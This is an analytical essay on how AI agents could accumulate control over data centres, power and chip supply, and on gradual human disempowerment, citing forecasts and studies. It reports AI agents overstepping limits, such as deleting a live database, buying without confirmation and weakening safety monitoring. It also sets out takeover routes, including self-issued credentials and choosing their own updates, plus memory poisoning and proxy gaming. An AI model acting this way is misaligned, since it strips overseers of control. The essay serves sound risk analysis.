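The fifth permission lets the agent sign contracts for servers, electricity or space in data centres. The company gets better timing and perhaps better prices, because the agent can compare hundreds of offers and order months before a shortage. People can still block a payment or cancel an order, but a three-year contract is much harder to reverse than a server rented by the hour. To take over purchasing again, the company would need planners who understand the forecasts behind existing orders, and it would have to honour those orders in the meantime. People would still have to build and repair whatever the agent bought.

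AI agents that handle money can get the amounts wrong, which is a reason for caution about letting them spend it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated customer service, where they could issue refunds and change bookings. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. This was still true of recent models, though they broke the rules much less often.

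The sixth permission covers credentials and model updates. Programs in a large data centre use keys to prove to one another that they are allowed to connect. An agent that replaces these keys every hour improves security by making stolen ones nearly useless. But the engineers' own access would then depend on keys that the agent issues.

People could keep a separate set of emergency credentials that the agent can't change. Without these, taking back the agent's permission would mean replacing every key while the service kept running. Replacing 50,000 keys at ten minutes each would take one person more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. A program could do it much faster, but the agent is the program normally used for this.

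An agent that controlled model updates could choose its own replacement. The company would get faster upgrades and would not have to test each new version by hand. People could reinstall an older version if they had kept one and other systems still worked with it. An operator who let the agent choose new versions would give up part of the role that keeps AI systems domesticated, which is like a breeder's role in choosing which animals reproduce.

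A real company could grant these permissions in a different order, or several at once. The sixth would still matter most, because an agent that can issue credentials could give itself any of the others.

### Agents that exceeded their permissions

An agent can also do things people have not permitted. Rabanser and colleagues cite two cases from 2025. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its own agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

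In the Replit case, the company had withheld permission only verbally, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the database. The read-only accounts at AWS are a better safeguard because they don't rely on the agent to follow instructions. Restricting access becomes less useful with each new permission the agent is given. An agent whose job includes deleting old data needs to be able to delete, and no access setting can fully separate the right deletions from the wrong ones.

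An agent's memory can be a weak point even when its access is narrow. Somarouthu's team stores each correction an engineer makes and gives it to the agent in every later session. The system that collects these corrections once accepted any pending text. A false correction could mislead thousands of later investigations, although the agent's read-only access would limit the direct damage.

### Responsibility in teams of agents

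A large operator would probably use many agents, each responsible for part of the system. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that teams of agents can act less safely than one agent running on the same model. In the main experiment, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They couldn't meet both, so they had to choose which mattered more.

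Each team had a project manager and eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less with two weaker models.

The agents in teams mostly did only their own tasks. They tested the whole program less often, discovered harm less often and were less likely to attempt a repair when they found it. Together, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else.

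The evidence for this explanation is weaker in a second experiment, where agents built a program that recommends news articles. The gap there was between 3 and 17 points, and diffusion of responsibility clearly explained part of it for only one of the five models. The study used only Claude models and didn't include any operations tasks.

Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably close the gap. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent that was responsible for the whole system and could change any file in it. This conflicts with the usual advice to give each agent only the access its task requires. Narrow permissions limit the damage one agent can do, but they may also leave no agent able to notice or repair a problem that spans several parts. A person could serve as safety lead instead, but would face the same volume of changes that led the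 company to give up review.

### Would companies trust unreliable agents with infrastructure?

A natural objection is that this sequence will stall early because no sensible company would let an unreliable agent run its data centres. Rabanser and colleagues provide good evidence that agents are unreliable. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. The models became much more accurate over that period, but their overall reliability improved only slightly.

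One of the study's measures is consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64. Consistency was low for all the models, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

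Such weaknesses matter more at the scale of infrastructure. If an agent makes 20,000 changes a day and 99.9% of them are correct, it still makes 20 mistakes a day. Most would be minor and easy to undo, but the company can't know in advance which ones will be serious or hard to undo. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster.

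The study is a limited guide to operations because it used only two sets of tasks, general research and customer service, and one agent design for each. Some aspects of reliability did improve. Recent models were better at estimating their own chance of success, which matters here because an agent that does this well can call an engineer when that chance is low.

The main reply to the objection is that companies can grant permissions one at a time, with reliability determining when an agent gets the next one. Rabanser and colleagues themselves recommend that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before they move an agent from a trial to live use, and that the requirements rise with the agent's autonomy. Following this advice would prevent many accidents, but it is also a procedure for handing over control, since an agent that meets the requirement gets the permission.

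Companies may hand work to AI before it is highly reliable. Coding assistants became popular while they still made many mistakes, because people checked their work. An agent that restarts failed servers at night only needs to be more reliable than a tired engineer doing the same job. After a year without a serious accident, the company has a record that supports giving the agent more work, and it may also have fewer engineers who could do the job without it.

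Such a record is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If an agent has made *n* changes without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, the usual 95% upper limit. After a month of 600,000 changes with no serious failure, the limit is one failure in 200,000 changes, or one every ten days at the same pace. A full year without one would lower the limit to about one every four months, if the work and the agent stayed the same. But a company that updates its model every few months never collects a full year of evidence about the agent it is running.

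## How long will AI depend on human labour for chips, power and repairs?

Even an AI agent with every permission in a data centre would still need people to replace broken parts, keep the power on and make new chips. Forecasts of when this dependence will end range from about ten years to never. If everyone disappeared today, the electricity would fail first, and most data centres would probably stop within about three days. But AI systems could need human workers without being under human control, because an AI-run company could pay people to do the work.

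### Cotra's test of self-sufficiency

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed self-sufficient AI as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual name for AI that can do most human work. A self-sufficient AI population, including the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support it, could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

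To survive, AI systems would have to repair and eventually replace the power lines, buildings and machines they depend on. They could at first grow by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. To keep growing, they would eventually have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power plants.

AI systems with all the necessary skills could still fail the test. If people were still running the power plants when everyone died, the systems might not be able to build enough robots before the power failed. Cotra expects any gap between having the skills and using them to be short, because AI companies and chipmakers will race to automate their own work. She also expects a period in which people still do occasional tasks throughout the industry and nobody is sure how hard they would be to replace.

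In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three milestones in removing people from a sector of the economy.

| Milestone | What would happen if all the people left |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output would fall drastically, but not to zero |
| Parity | Output would fall by less than if all the AI systems left |
| Supremacy | Output would rise |

Farming hasn't reached adequacy, because removing people would reduce yields to zero, while removing machines would probably reduce them by well over 90%. Chess has reached supremacy, because a person can only slow a chess computer down.

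Cotra thinks AI research is close to adequacy and may have passed it already. She expects parity a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. She thinks the resulting systems would learn physical skills from much less data than today's models need, so automating AI production, from chips to power plants, would mostly require building enough robots. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, she suggested that AI systems better than the best experts at all remote work could automate AI production within a year or two, using human labour to build their first robots.

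An industry could reach adequacy without being self-sufficient, because self-sufficiency also requires replacing hardware as fast as it wears out. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that an AI chip lasts about five to seven years. If chips last six years, the industry has to replace about 17% of them each year to keep the number constant. If it could replace only 5% a year without human labour, the AI population would shrink.

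### Servers and cooling

Data centres need few people once they are running. According to Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs* (2026), an AI data centre employs 15 to 300 people, though Meta's $50 billion Hyperion site in Louisiana will have about 1,000 permanent jobs. Many of these workers spend most of their time walking the floor to find faults and upgrade equipment. Meta is testing robots that can move around a data centre, plug in network cables and press power buttons.

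Large clusters fail often. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of failures in a training cluster, cites an estimate that 100,000 processors would have a failure about every 30 minutes, or 48 a day. Software can fix some failures by restarting the job on the same machines. *Leto* (2026) reports that this worked for 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and for 73% in a smaller study. At those rates, between 13 and 37 of the 48 daily failures would need a reset, a repair or a new part.

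Without repairs, a data centre would decline slowly. Training a large model uses thousands of processors together, so one fault can interrupt the whole job, but running a copy of the trained model takes far fewer. If 25 of a data centre's 100,000 processors failed permanently each day, about 9% would be gone after a year. Network equipment would last longer. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that at Alibaba, 0.057% of the links between servers and their switches fail each month and 0.051% of the switches have critical errors. At constant monthly rates, about 97% of both would still work after five years without repair.

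Operators also keep spare machines. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) projected that large systems would need 5% to 20% extra capacity to cope with processor failures. Cooling is a more serious weakness, because one leak or failed pump can stop many servers at once.

Robots could take over much of this work, but probably not the rarest repairs. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes a maintenance plan for data centres in space, where sending a technician would be extremely expensive. Dedicated machines and supervised robots would do the standard work, about one operation a day for a one-megawatt cluster. People would still handle rare mechanical and fluid failures and any assembly work that nobody has done before. Technicians on Earth are much cheaper, so operators there have less reason to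 automate even the standard work.

### Electricity

*When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, SDStaff Una's answer to a reader's question, gives one of the more detailed estimates of how long the grid would last without operators. Una drew on months spent in power-plant control rooms and also considered what would happen if a few operators stayed at work.

| Type of plant | With nobody there | With operators but no new fuel |
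|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12–18 hours | 45–60 days, or six months or more at reduced output |
| Gas | 1–3 days, until pipeline pressure drops | Little longer, because most plants store almost no gas |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | Perhaps a year or more |
| Hydroelectric | Days to weeks | Until an essential part wears out |

The grid would fail sooner than its best plants, because each plant that shuts down puts more strain on the others. Una expected most of the United States and Canada to lose power within 24 hours, but made that estimate when coal supplied about half of US electricity. Coal supplies much less now, so the grid might last somewhat longer, though the gas plants that replaced much of that coal depend on pipelines that also need people and power.

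Most data centres would then switch to backup generators. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) reports that these generators have a 40% failure rate and that most would run for no more than one or two days without people to refuel and maintain them. Many telephone and internet facilities have only four to eight hours of battery power, according to Practical Engineering (2022), so AI systems in different data centres could lose contact with each other before their own power ran out.

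AI systems that already ran the control rooms could keep the power on for longer. Coal plants need an operator to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours, and software could do this. AI systems could also cut off other customers and send the remaining power to a few data centres. The estimates for plants with operators but no new fuel fit this case better. The AI systems would still need machines to move coal, refuel reactors and repair fallen lines.

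Robots in 2026 can do only part of that work. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 81,000 four-legged robots in 2025, mostly for inspection, security and surveillance. These robots can find a damaged power line, but a person usually has to repair it.

A few sites might last much longer. National Geographic suggests that a local grid with solar panels, batteries and automatic controls could run for weeks or possibly years without people. A small number of AI systems could keep running there until the cooling failed or the chips wore out.

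### Chips, materials and transport

A grid failure would stop chip factories and threaten AI systems within days. If chip production stopped but the power stayed on, the threat would develop over years, because AI systems could keep running on existing chips. Suppose the number of AI chips had been doubling every year and each chip lasted exactly six years. About half of the chips would be less than a year old when production stopped, and those would still be working five years later.

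In modern chip factories, machines already carry wafers from one step to the next, but people still maintain the equipment, install new machines and work out why a batch has failed. Much of the knowledge this work requires is local and unwritten. AI Impacts notes that engineers learn it through apprenticeship and experience, and that other organisations have found it hard to copy.

The factories also depend on a few suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers, and these machines contain parts from many specialised firms. An AI population could not easily keep a small part of this industry running for itself. In the blog post *Silicon leash*, dnhkng says a chip factory becomes unsustainable when its output falls to 50% to 60% of capacity. That limit is economic, but a factory running at half capacity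 also needs much the same maintenance as a full one.

Some mines already use driverless trucks, and driverless taxis work in several cities. People still repair the vehicles and handle unusual loads and other tasks the machines can't. These jobs are also widely scattered. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Cotra in *Asterisk* magazine, the journalist Timothy B. Lee points out that if AI needs a resource from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the work.

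Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people. She wants researchers to map the whole industry, count the people and robots at each step, and track how the number of people changes.

### How many robots it would take

Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. However, most of these robots can't do much useful work, and most buyers want them for research or marketing. Manufacturers also made about 570,000 robotic arms, largely for electronics and car factories.

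Production of humanoid robots could grow quickly if they became useful. The main bottleneck is the supply of high-precision reducers, gearboxes that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Existing supply would allow about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

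The number of robots at work also depends on how long each one lasts. Once production is steady,

working robots = robots made per year × working life in years

If 10 million robots were built each year and each lasted five years, 50 million would be working at any time. If each lasted one year, there would be 10 million, and if each lasted one week, fewer than 200,000. One robot might replace several workers because it doesn't need to sleep, but only if it can do their jobs reliably.

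On these figures, AI could still become self-sufficient by 2036, but probably only if useful, durable robots exist within the next few years, because factories would then need time to make tens of millions of them.

### The debate between Cotra and Lee

In the *Asterisk* debate, Cotra repeated her forecast that AI would more likely than not stop depending on human labour within ten years. Lee put the chance of this happening within 20 years below 10%. He gave a median of 50 years and a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen.

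Cotra and Lee disagree first about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mostly their intelligence, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough, especially their hands, energy use and durability. A robot whose elbow motor fails after a week isn't economical, however intelligent it is. Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, also doubts that current humanoids will learn to use their hands skilfully, despite the money investors are spending on training them.

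The best reply is that much physical work doesn't need a human-like hand. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and that amputees farm and weld with simple metal hooks. These examples show that a capable controller can do a lot with crude equipment, but they are weaker evidence about durability and cost, Lee's main concerns.

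Lee's forecast draws on his reporting about delivery robots and driverless cars. Six years before the debate, he saw small robots delivering lunches at a university and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them has grown, but the robots are still uncommon. Waymo's taxis took years to go from handling 99% of situations to being reliable enough to run without a driver, and Lee expects it will be years more before they replace most taxis. Brooks similarly argues that getting a technology to work at scale is far harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

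Unwritten knowledge could also slow automation. Lee imagines that every employee in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down.

Cotra answers that companies will train AI systems to do these jobs while the experts are still there, because it will be profitable. Cotra adds that more intelligent systems will be able to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. There are early signs of this in robotics. In *Import AI 463*, Clark (2026) describes software from NVIDIA researchers that lets physical robots run their own cycle of experiments, though Clark calls it crude. Trial and error would be much slower in a chip factory, where a batch of wafers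 takes months to finish and a mistake can be very expensive.

Lee questions how much chipmakers would gain from automation, because replacing workers would save their salaries but wouldn't necessarily make a factory faster. Cotra replies that AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the main manufacturer of advanced chips, can make, so automation would be profitable if it helped the industry build more factories. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but suspects that scarce expertise limits their number more than routine labour does. If he is right, companies have even more reason to train AI systems on that expertise, but this will be harder than automating routine labour.

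Companies have less profit motive to automate production of the thousands of minor products that chip factories need. No company will spend a large sum to automate production of one obscure valve. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do this kind of work, much as general language models learned many office tasks at once. Lee expects companies to buy specialised machines that do 95% to 99% of a job and to hire a person for the rest.

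Binder argues that such remaining tasks wouldn't prevent rapid growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers could leave the other 19 and concentrate on that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. Using US data on what 402 industries buy from each other, Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. The calculation assumes that AI can already do the work, so it doesn't show when AI will be able to. Production could grow 20-fold and still fail Cotra's test, because it would stop if the remaining people died.

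Cotra and Lee mostly agree on what to watch. Cotra would expect self-sufficiency later if general-purpose robotics stagnated, or if machines didn't take over more of the work of making chips and generating power. Lee would expect it sooner if cheap, reliable humanoids spread quickly, even if their hands were poor. If specialised robots spread but humanoids didn't, he would take it as a sign that people were still essential.

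The same news could therefore support both Cotra's view and Lee's. If specialised machines raised automation in a chip factory from 90% to 99%, Cotra could call it progress towards self-sufficiency, while Lee could say he had expected it. Data on how long humanoids work between repairs would be more useful for deciding between the two views, and so would a count of the people the industry still needs, which Cotra has proposed.

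### Would needing human workers give people control?

Lee argues in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that nobody can control the world without workers, infrastructure and natural resources, so people could prevent an AI takeover by keeping firm control of the physical world. That could work if people keep the authority to decide what power plants and factories do. Supplying the labour isn't enough, since a technician who repairs a server usually has no say over what runs on it.

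An AI-run company that relied on human technicians would fail Cotra's test, because it could not keep running if everyone died. But it could operate for decades while people were alive, paying its technicians well, giving them safe conditions and telling them no more than the job requires. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and stay in control while depending on people for important physical tasks.

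The work might not require much expertise. In the debate, Cotra describes people wearing head cameras and earpieces who follow an AI's instructions. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could replace the workers. He believes it would take tens of millions of people, though, and hopes they would refuse. *The industrial explosion* treats AI-directed labour as the first stage of rapid industrial growth and estimates that it could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Companies that grew this fast could afford high wages.

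Borretti's *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* makes the best case that workers have a veto. Lorry drivers can halt an economy by striking, and soldiers can mutiny, so even very powerful people depend on others' cooperation. But a strike works only if enough people join it and the employer can't replace them. If each of *n* qualified people independently refuses a job with probability *q*, the chance that they all refuse is *q*^*n*. If *q* is 90%, that chance is about 35% for ten people and less than one in 30,000 for a hundred, so an AI-run company that needed one electrician would almost certainly find one.

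Workers could improve these odds by acting together, as unions do, but they would have to accept that shutting down the power plants that supply data centres would also cut power to homes and hospitals. As automation reduces the number of workers, each remaining specialist becomes harder to replace, but the company also has fewer people to win over. Cotra warns that once AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, a small group of coerced or willing helpers could be enough for a takeover.

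A few suppliers have much more leverage than ordinary workers. If ASML refused to sell or service its machines, a chipmaker couldn't hire another company to replace it, and building a rival would take many years. In 2019, the Dutch government stopped ASML from exporting its most advanced machines to China. A similar ban could prevent an AI-run company from expanding its chip production, even if millions of people were willing to work for it.

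If a supplier refused to sell chips to AI-run companies, the effect would be slow, because AI systems could keep using the chips they already had. The refusal would also harm everyone else who needed chips, unless the supplier could tell which customers were AI-run. That could be hard, because AI-run companies could buy chips through ordinary firms or rent computing power from them. The supplier's managers would have to give up a very large customer, and they might depend on AI systems in their own factories.

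AI Impacts argues that an AI planning to survive without people would have to test its ability to make chips and run a power grid, and that people could detect these tests much more easily than deception. This is a good argument about a secret plan, but it is less reassuring if the testing happens as ordinary business, with chipmakers and power companies publicly automating one job after another to save money.

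## Why might people give up control without anyone deciding to?

People could lose control through many separate decisions to use AI, each sensible for whoever makes it. A firm might automate its purchasing because a rival has done so, and a government might automate its tax office to save money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such decisions also make companies and governments need people less, which weakens one of their main reasons for serving them. Each part of this process has some historical precedent, but there is very little evidence so far that AI has started it. The least certain step is that people would fail to use their votes, property and AI advisers to stop it.

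### The argument in four premises

Kulveit and colleagues make six core claims, which reduce to four premises:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI can replace most of that participation.
3. Companies and states that keep people in place lose ground to those that replace them.
4. Losses of human influence in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another.

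If all four are true, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes even though no AI system ever tried to take power from them. In the milder case, relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but direct a shrinking share of what happens. In the more severe case, absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford food, energy or land while the economy grows.

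Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future but give no probability or timetable, as EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) points out. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher they quote, estimated in 2024 that there was a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, with most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. His estimate is a personal judgement about a process that nobody has observed.

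### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence institutions without trying, because institutions can't work without people. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because it has always been there.

The coffee trade is an economic example. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee to strangers for wages, which they spend on things they want, so companies that make what people want tend to grow. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI did the farming, shipping and serving, coffee might be cheaper, but the money would go to whoever owned the AI systems. Companies would then have less reason to make what former baristas want.

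Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. To compete with other states, they needed educated workers and motivated armies, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs guards, and guards can refuse an order. Culture depends on people too, because ideas have needed human minds to spread. A belief that ruins its holders tends to disappear when their community fails.

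Being needed for their labour doesn't guarantee people a say, however. Slave economies depended on people they treated brutally. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that dependence sets limits, for instance because a state that can't feed its workers eventually collapses. The premise is more convincing for people who can also refuse to cooperate, such as skilled workers with a union or soldiers who share a barracks.

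### Replacement and competition

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do something more complex. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody has to know what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could do the complex work too, leaving displaced workers no harder job to move to. AI is also cheaper to expand than a human workforce. A company can copy a trained model in hours, while a new employee needs years of education. Employers have to pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, most of which don't apply to software.

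Expecting AI to replace people can make it happen sooner. Armstrong and Shah (2026) recall in *Humans in the Loop* that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton once warned medical schools to stop training radiologists. If the schools had listened, hospitals would now have fewer radiologists and more reason to rely on AI, whether or not the AI was ready. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment.

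Competition could force people to hand decisions to AI even if they don't want to. Suppose a wholesaler has sales of $100 million and costs of $94 million. A rival lets AI do its buying and saves enough to cut its prices by 4%. If the wholesaler matches those prices and sells the same quantity, its profit falls from $6 million to $2 million. If a second round of price cuts takes another $4 million off its sales, it loses $2 million a year. The owner may prefer human buyers, but can't afford to keep them after the second round.

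This example assumes that the rival's AI buys better than human buyers and that customers care mainly about price. A company with loyal customers or a monopoly could keep its human buyers for decades. A government could also require every wholesaler to employ human buyers, which would remove the disadvantage at home but not against foreign competitors. The premise is therefore most plausible for industries with thin margins and international trade, and for armies that fear falling behind.

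### How the losses reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between the economy, the state and public opinion can spread harm from one to another, even though people might hope that the state would protect them from the economy or that public opinion would restrain both. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to influence policy and public attitudes, which protected those profits. An industry that profits from replacing people could do the same.

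Some remedies for people's loss of economic power may weaken their influence over government. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would have money, but they would depend on a government that needed their taxes less. Suppose the government now raises 80 of its 100 units of revenue from people's work and spending. If AI profits brought total revenue to 500 and people still paid 80, their share would fall from 80% to 16%. Even with everyone's taxes and income unchanged, a tax strike would put much less pressure on the government.

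AI systems can already pass on cultural patterns that nobody designed. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes behaved as a volatile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and companies included the text in the training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting can make an unrelated model behave like Sydney. This did little harm, but the pattern spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

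*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral begins with culture, because people use the values they get from it to govern the economy and the state. It cites social media recommendation algorithms as evidence, which it says have radicalised politics and shifted elections. Researchers still dispute how large those effects were. In the tobacco case money came first, so it may not matter much whether the spiral starts with culture.

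Others doubt that people would stay passive for so long. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include feedback that worsens the loss of influence but hardly any that slows it. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that the workers at risk this time are often skilled professionals, who may organise better, and that Europe, China and the United States will adopt AI under very different laws.

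The objection gives good reason to doubt that the outcome would be the same everywhere. It is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider whether the state and culture could slow the process and argue that both could fail to do so. The loom-breakers' resistance failed too, and Jedlička himself expects AI to create a large group of people whose jobs and investments depend on it. They would resist any attempt to go back. Organised resistance could produce a compromise or a long conflict, and either would be less smooth than the scenario.

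### Optimising what people can measure

Two earlier accounts reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. The first half of Christiano's *What failure looks like* starts from the fact that AI systems are easier to train towards something measurable than towards what people want. For example, reported crimes are easier to measure than safety, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than real control over resources. *Sam Clarke's Shortform* gives the example of training a system to get positive feedback from its operator.

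At first, the measure tracks the goal, since fewer crimes usually mean fewer reports. But a powerful system searches a huge number of strategies, and some improve the measure without helping anyone, such as making crimes harder to report. When people notice, they add a rule or choose a better measure. Christiano expects these corrections to work for a while. But as the systems become more capable and the world more complicated, people find it harder to tell whether things are going well, because the information they rely on comes from systems trained to make the results look good.

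A simple case is a data-centre agent trained to maximise uptime. Any shutdown counts as a failure, even one the operator wants, which is close to the conflict that Zhang and colleagues created in their termination tests. Once somebody notices the problem, the operator can exclude planned shutdowns from the measure. Christiano's argument is weakest where people can check results directly, as with a bridge or a meal, and strongest for goals such as good government, where even experts disagree about what counts as success.

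His account requires AI systems that pursue the wrong goal. Kulveit and colleagues' argument could hold even if every system did exactly what its user asked, because each user might ask for something that weakened people in general.

### Production that runs on whoever fills the roles

The other account is Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. It also makes little difference who walks in front.

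Critch tells the same economic story in several versions. In the first, companies buy software that automates management, and those that don't buy it fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Human workers leave with generous retirement packages. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so nobody can prove in court that consumers have been harmed. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need and machines don't.

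In the second version, companies automate engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and regulators demand detailed reports. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance. Each version ends the same way because the pressure to produce more, faster, is the same. If Critch is right, closing one company or fixing one AI system would achieve little, because another would take over its role.

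One common criticism is that a company whose AI was faithful to its shareholders would also be automated and efficient, so it could compete without betraying them. This is a serious problem for the claim that competition alone is enough. Critch's companies are misaligned from the start, because their real objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" that developers tuned for productive business practices. If the companies were faithful to their shareholders, the story would still work for harms to people outside the company, such as polluted water, because the company would serve its owners at other people's expense. How badly people fared would then depend on how many of them were owners and whether governments could still regulate.

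### A loop through data centres

The same pressures could give AI systems more and more control over infrastructure. Suppose a delivery company lets AI set its prices and plan its routes. Profits rise, and the company spends part of them on more computing power. Its cloud provider, which already uses AI agents to forecast demand and order capacity, needs another data centre. A town sells the land and receives tax revenue, and the electricity company builds a new line. The cloud provider then lobbies for faster permits and an earlier grid connection, as any large company would. With more capacity, computing gets cheaper, and more delivery companies let AI make their decisions.

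People sign every contract in this loop, and no system in it is trying to gain control. Parts of the loop already exist. Private investment in AI in the United States was $109.1 billion in 2024, according to Columbia SIPA (2026), and Kulveit and colleagues note that AI companies have a financial reason to oppose some kinds of regulation.

Data centres could outbid people for electricity. Suppose a processor rents for $2 an hour and uses one kilowatt, including cooling. It earns $2 for each kilowatt-hour, while an American household pays roughly 20 cents. Even if three-quarters of that income went on hardware and buildings, the data centre could pay 50 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than the household pays. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of competition for land, energy and raw materials to be one way people could become unable to afford necessities in a rich economy. Regulators set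 most household tariffs, so families would keep their supply for as long as regulators could resist the pressure.

The town in this example keeps its legal right to refuse the next data centre. But if the existing ones pay 40% of its taxes and the operator responds to a refusal by moving elsewhere, the town could have to close a school. Residents have blocked some data centres, which shows that the loop can break. This is easiest before the first one opens, when the town has no tax revenue from data centres to lose.

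### States that live on oil

Oil states offer a partial test of the claim that governments serve people because they need them. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if it gets much of its revenue from resources such as oil instead of from its citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such governments can be more independent of their citizens. People who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal.

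*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI output, compares states that would live on taxes from AI to oil states. Its claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have used oil money to pay for health care, schools and public jobs. Citizens there have lived comfortably but had little power to choose or remove their rulers, which looks more like relative disempowerment than ruin.

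Norway is a counterexample. It was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, even with one of the world's largest public investment funds. Many of the autocratic oil states were autocratic before they found oil. The comparison therefore suggests that money that doesn't come from their people helps unaccountable rulers stay unaccountable, but it is much weaker evidence that such money can turn an established democracy into an autocracy.

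The Gulf states are also evidence against a simple version of the premise. Most residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreign workers. Their labour is essential, but they have almost no political influence, because employers can replace them and the state can send them home.

AI could make a government less dependent on its people than oil does. An oil state still needs police, soldiers, judges and clerks, and some of them may refuse to act against their neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI could replace these people too, and could help a government predict and stop protests. The comparison with oil states may therefore understate the danger.

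### Would ownership and votes be enough?

People would still own companies and elect governments, and neither right depends on having a job. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it.

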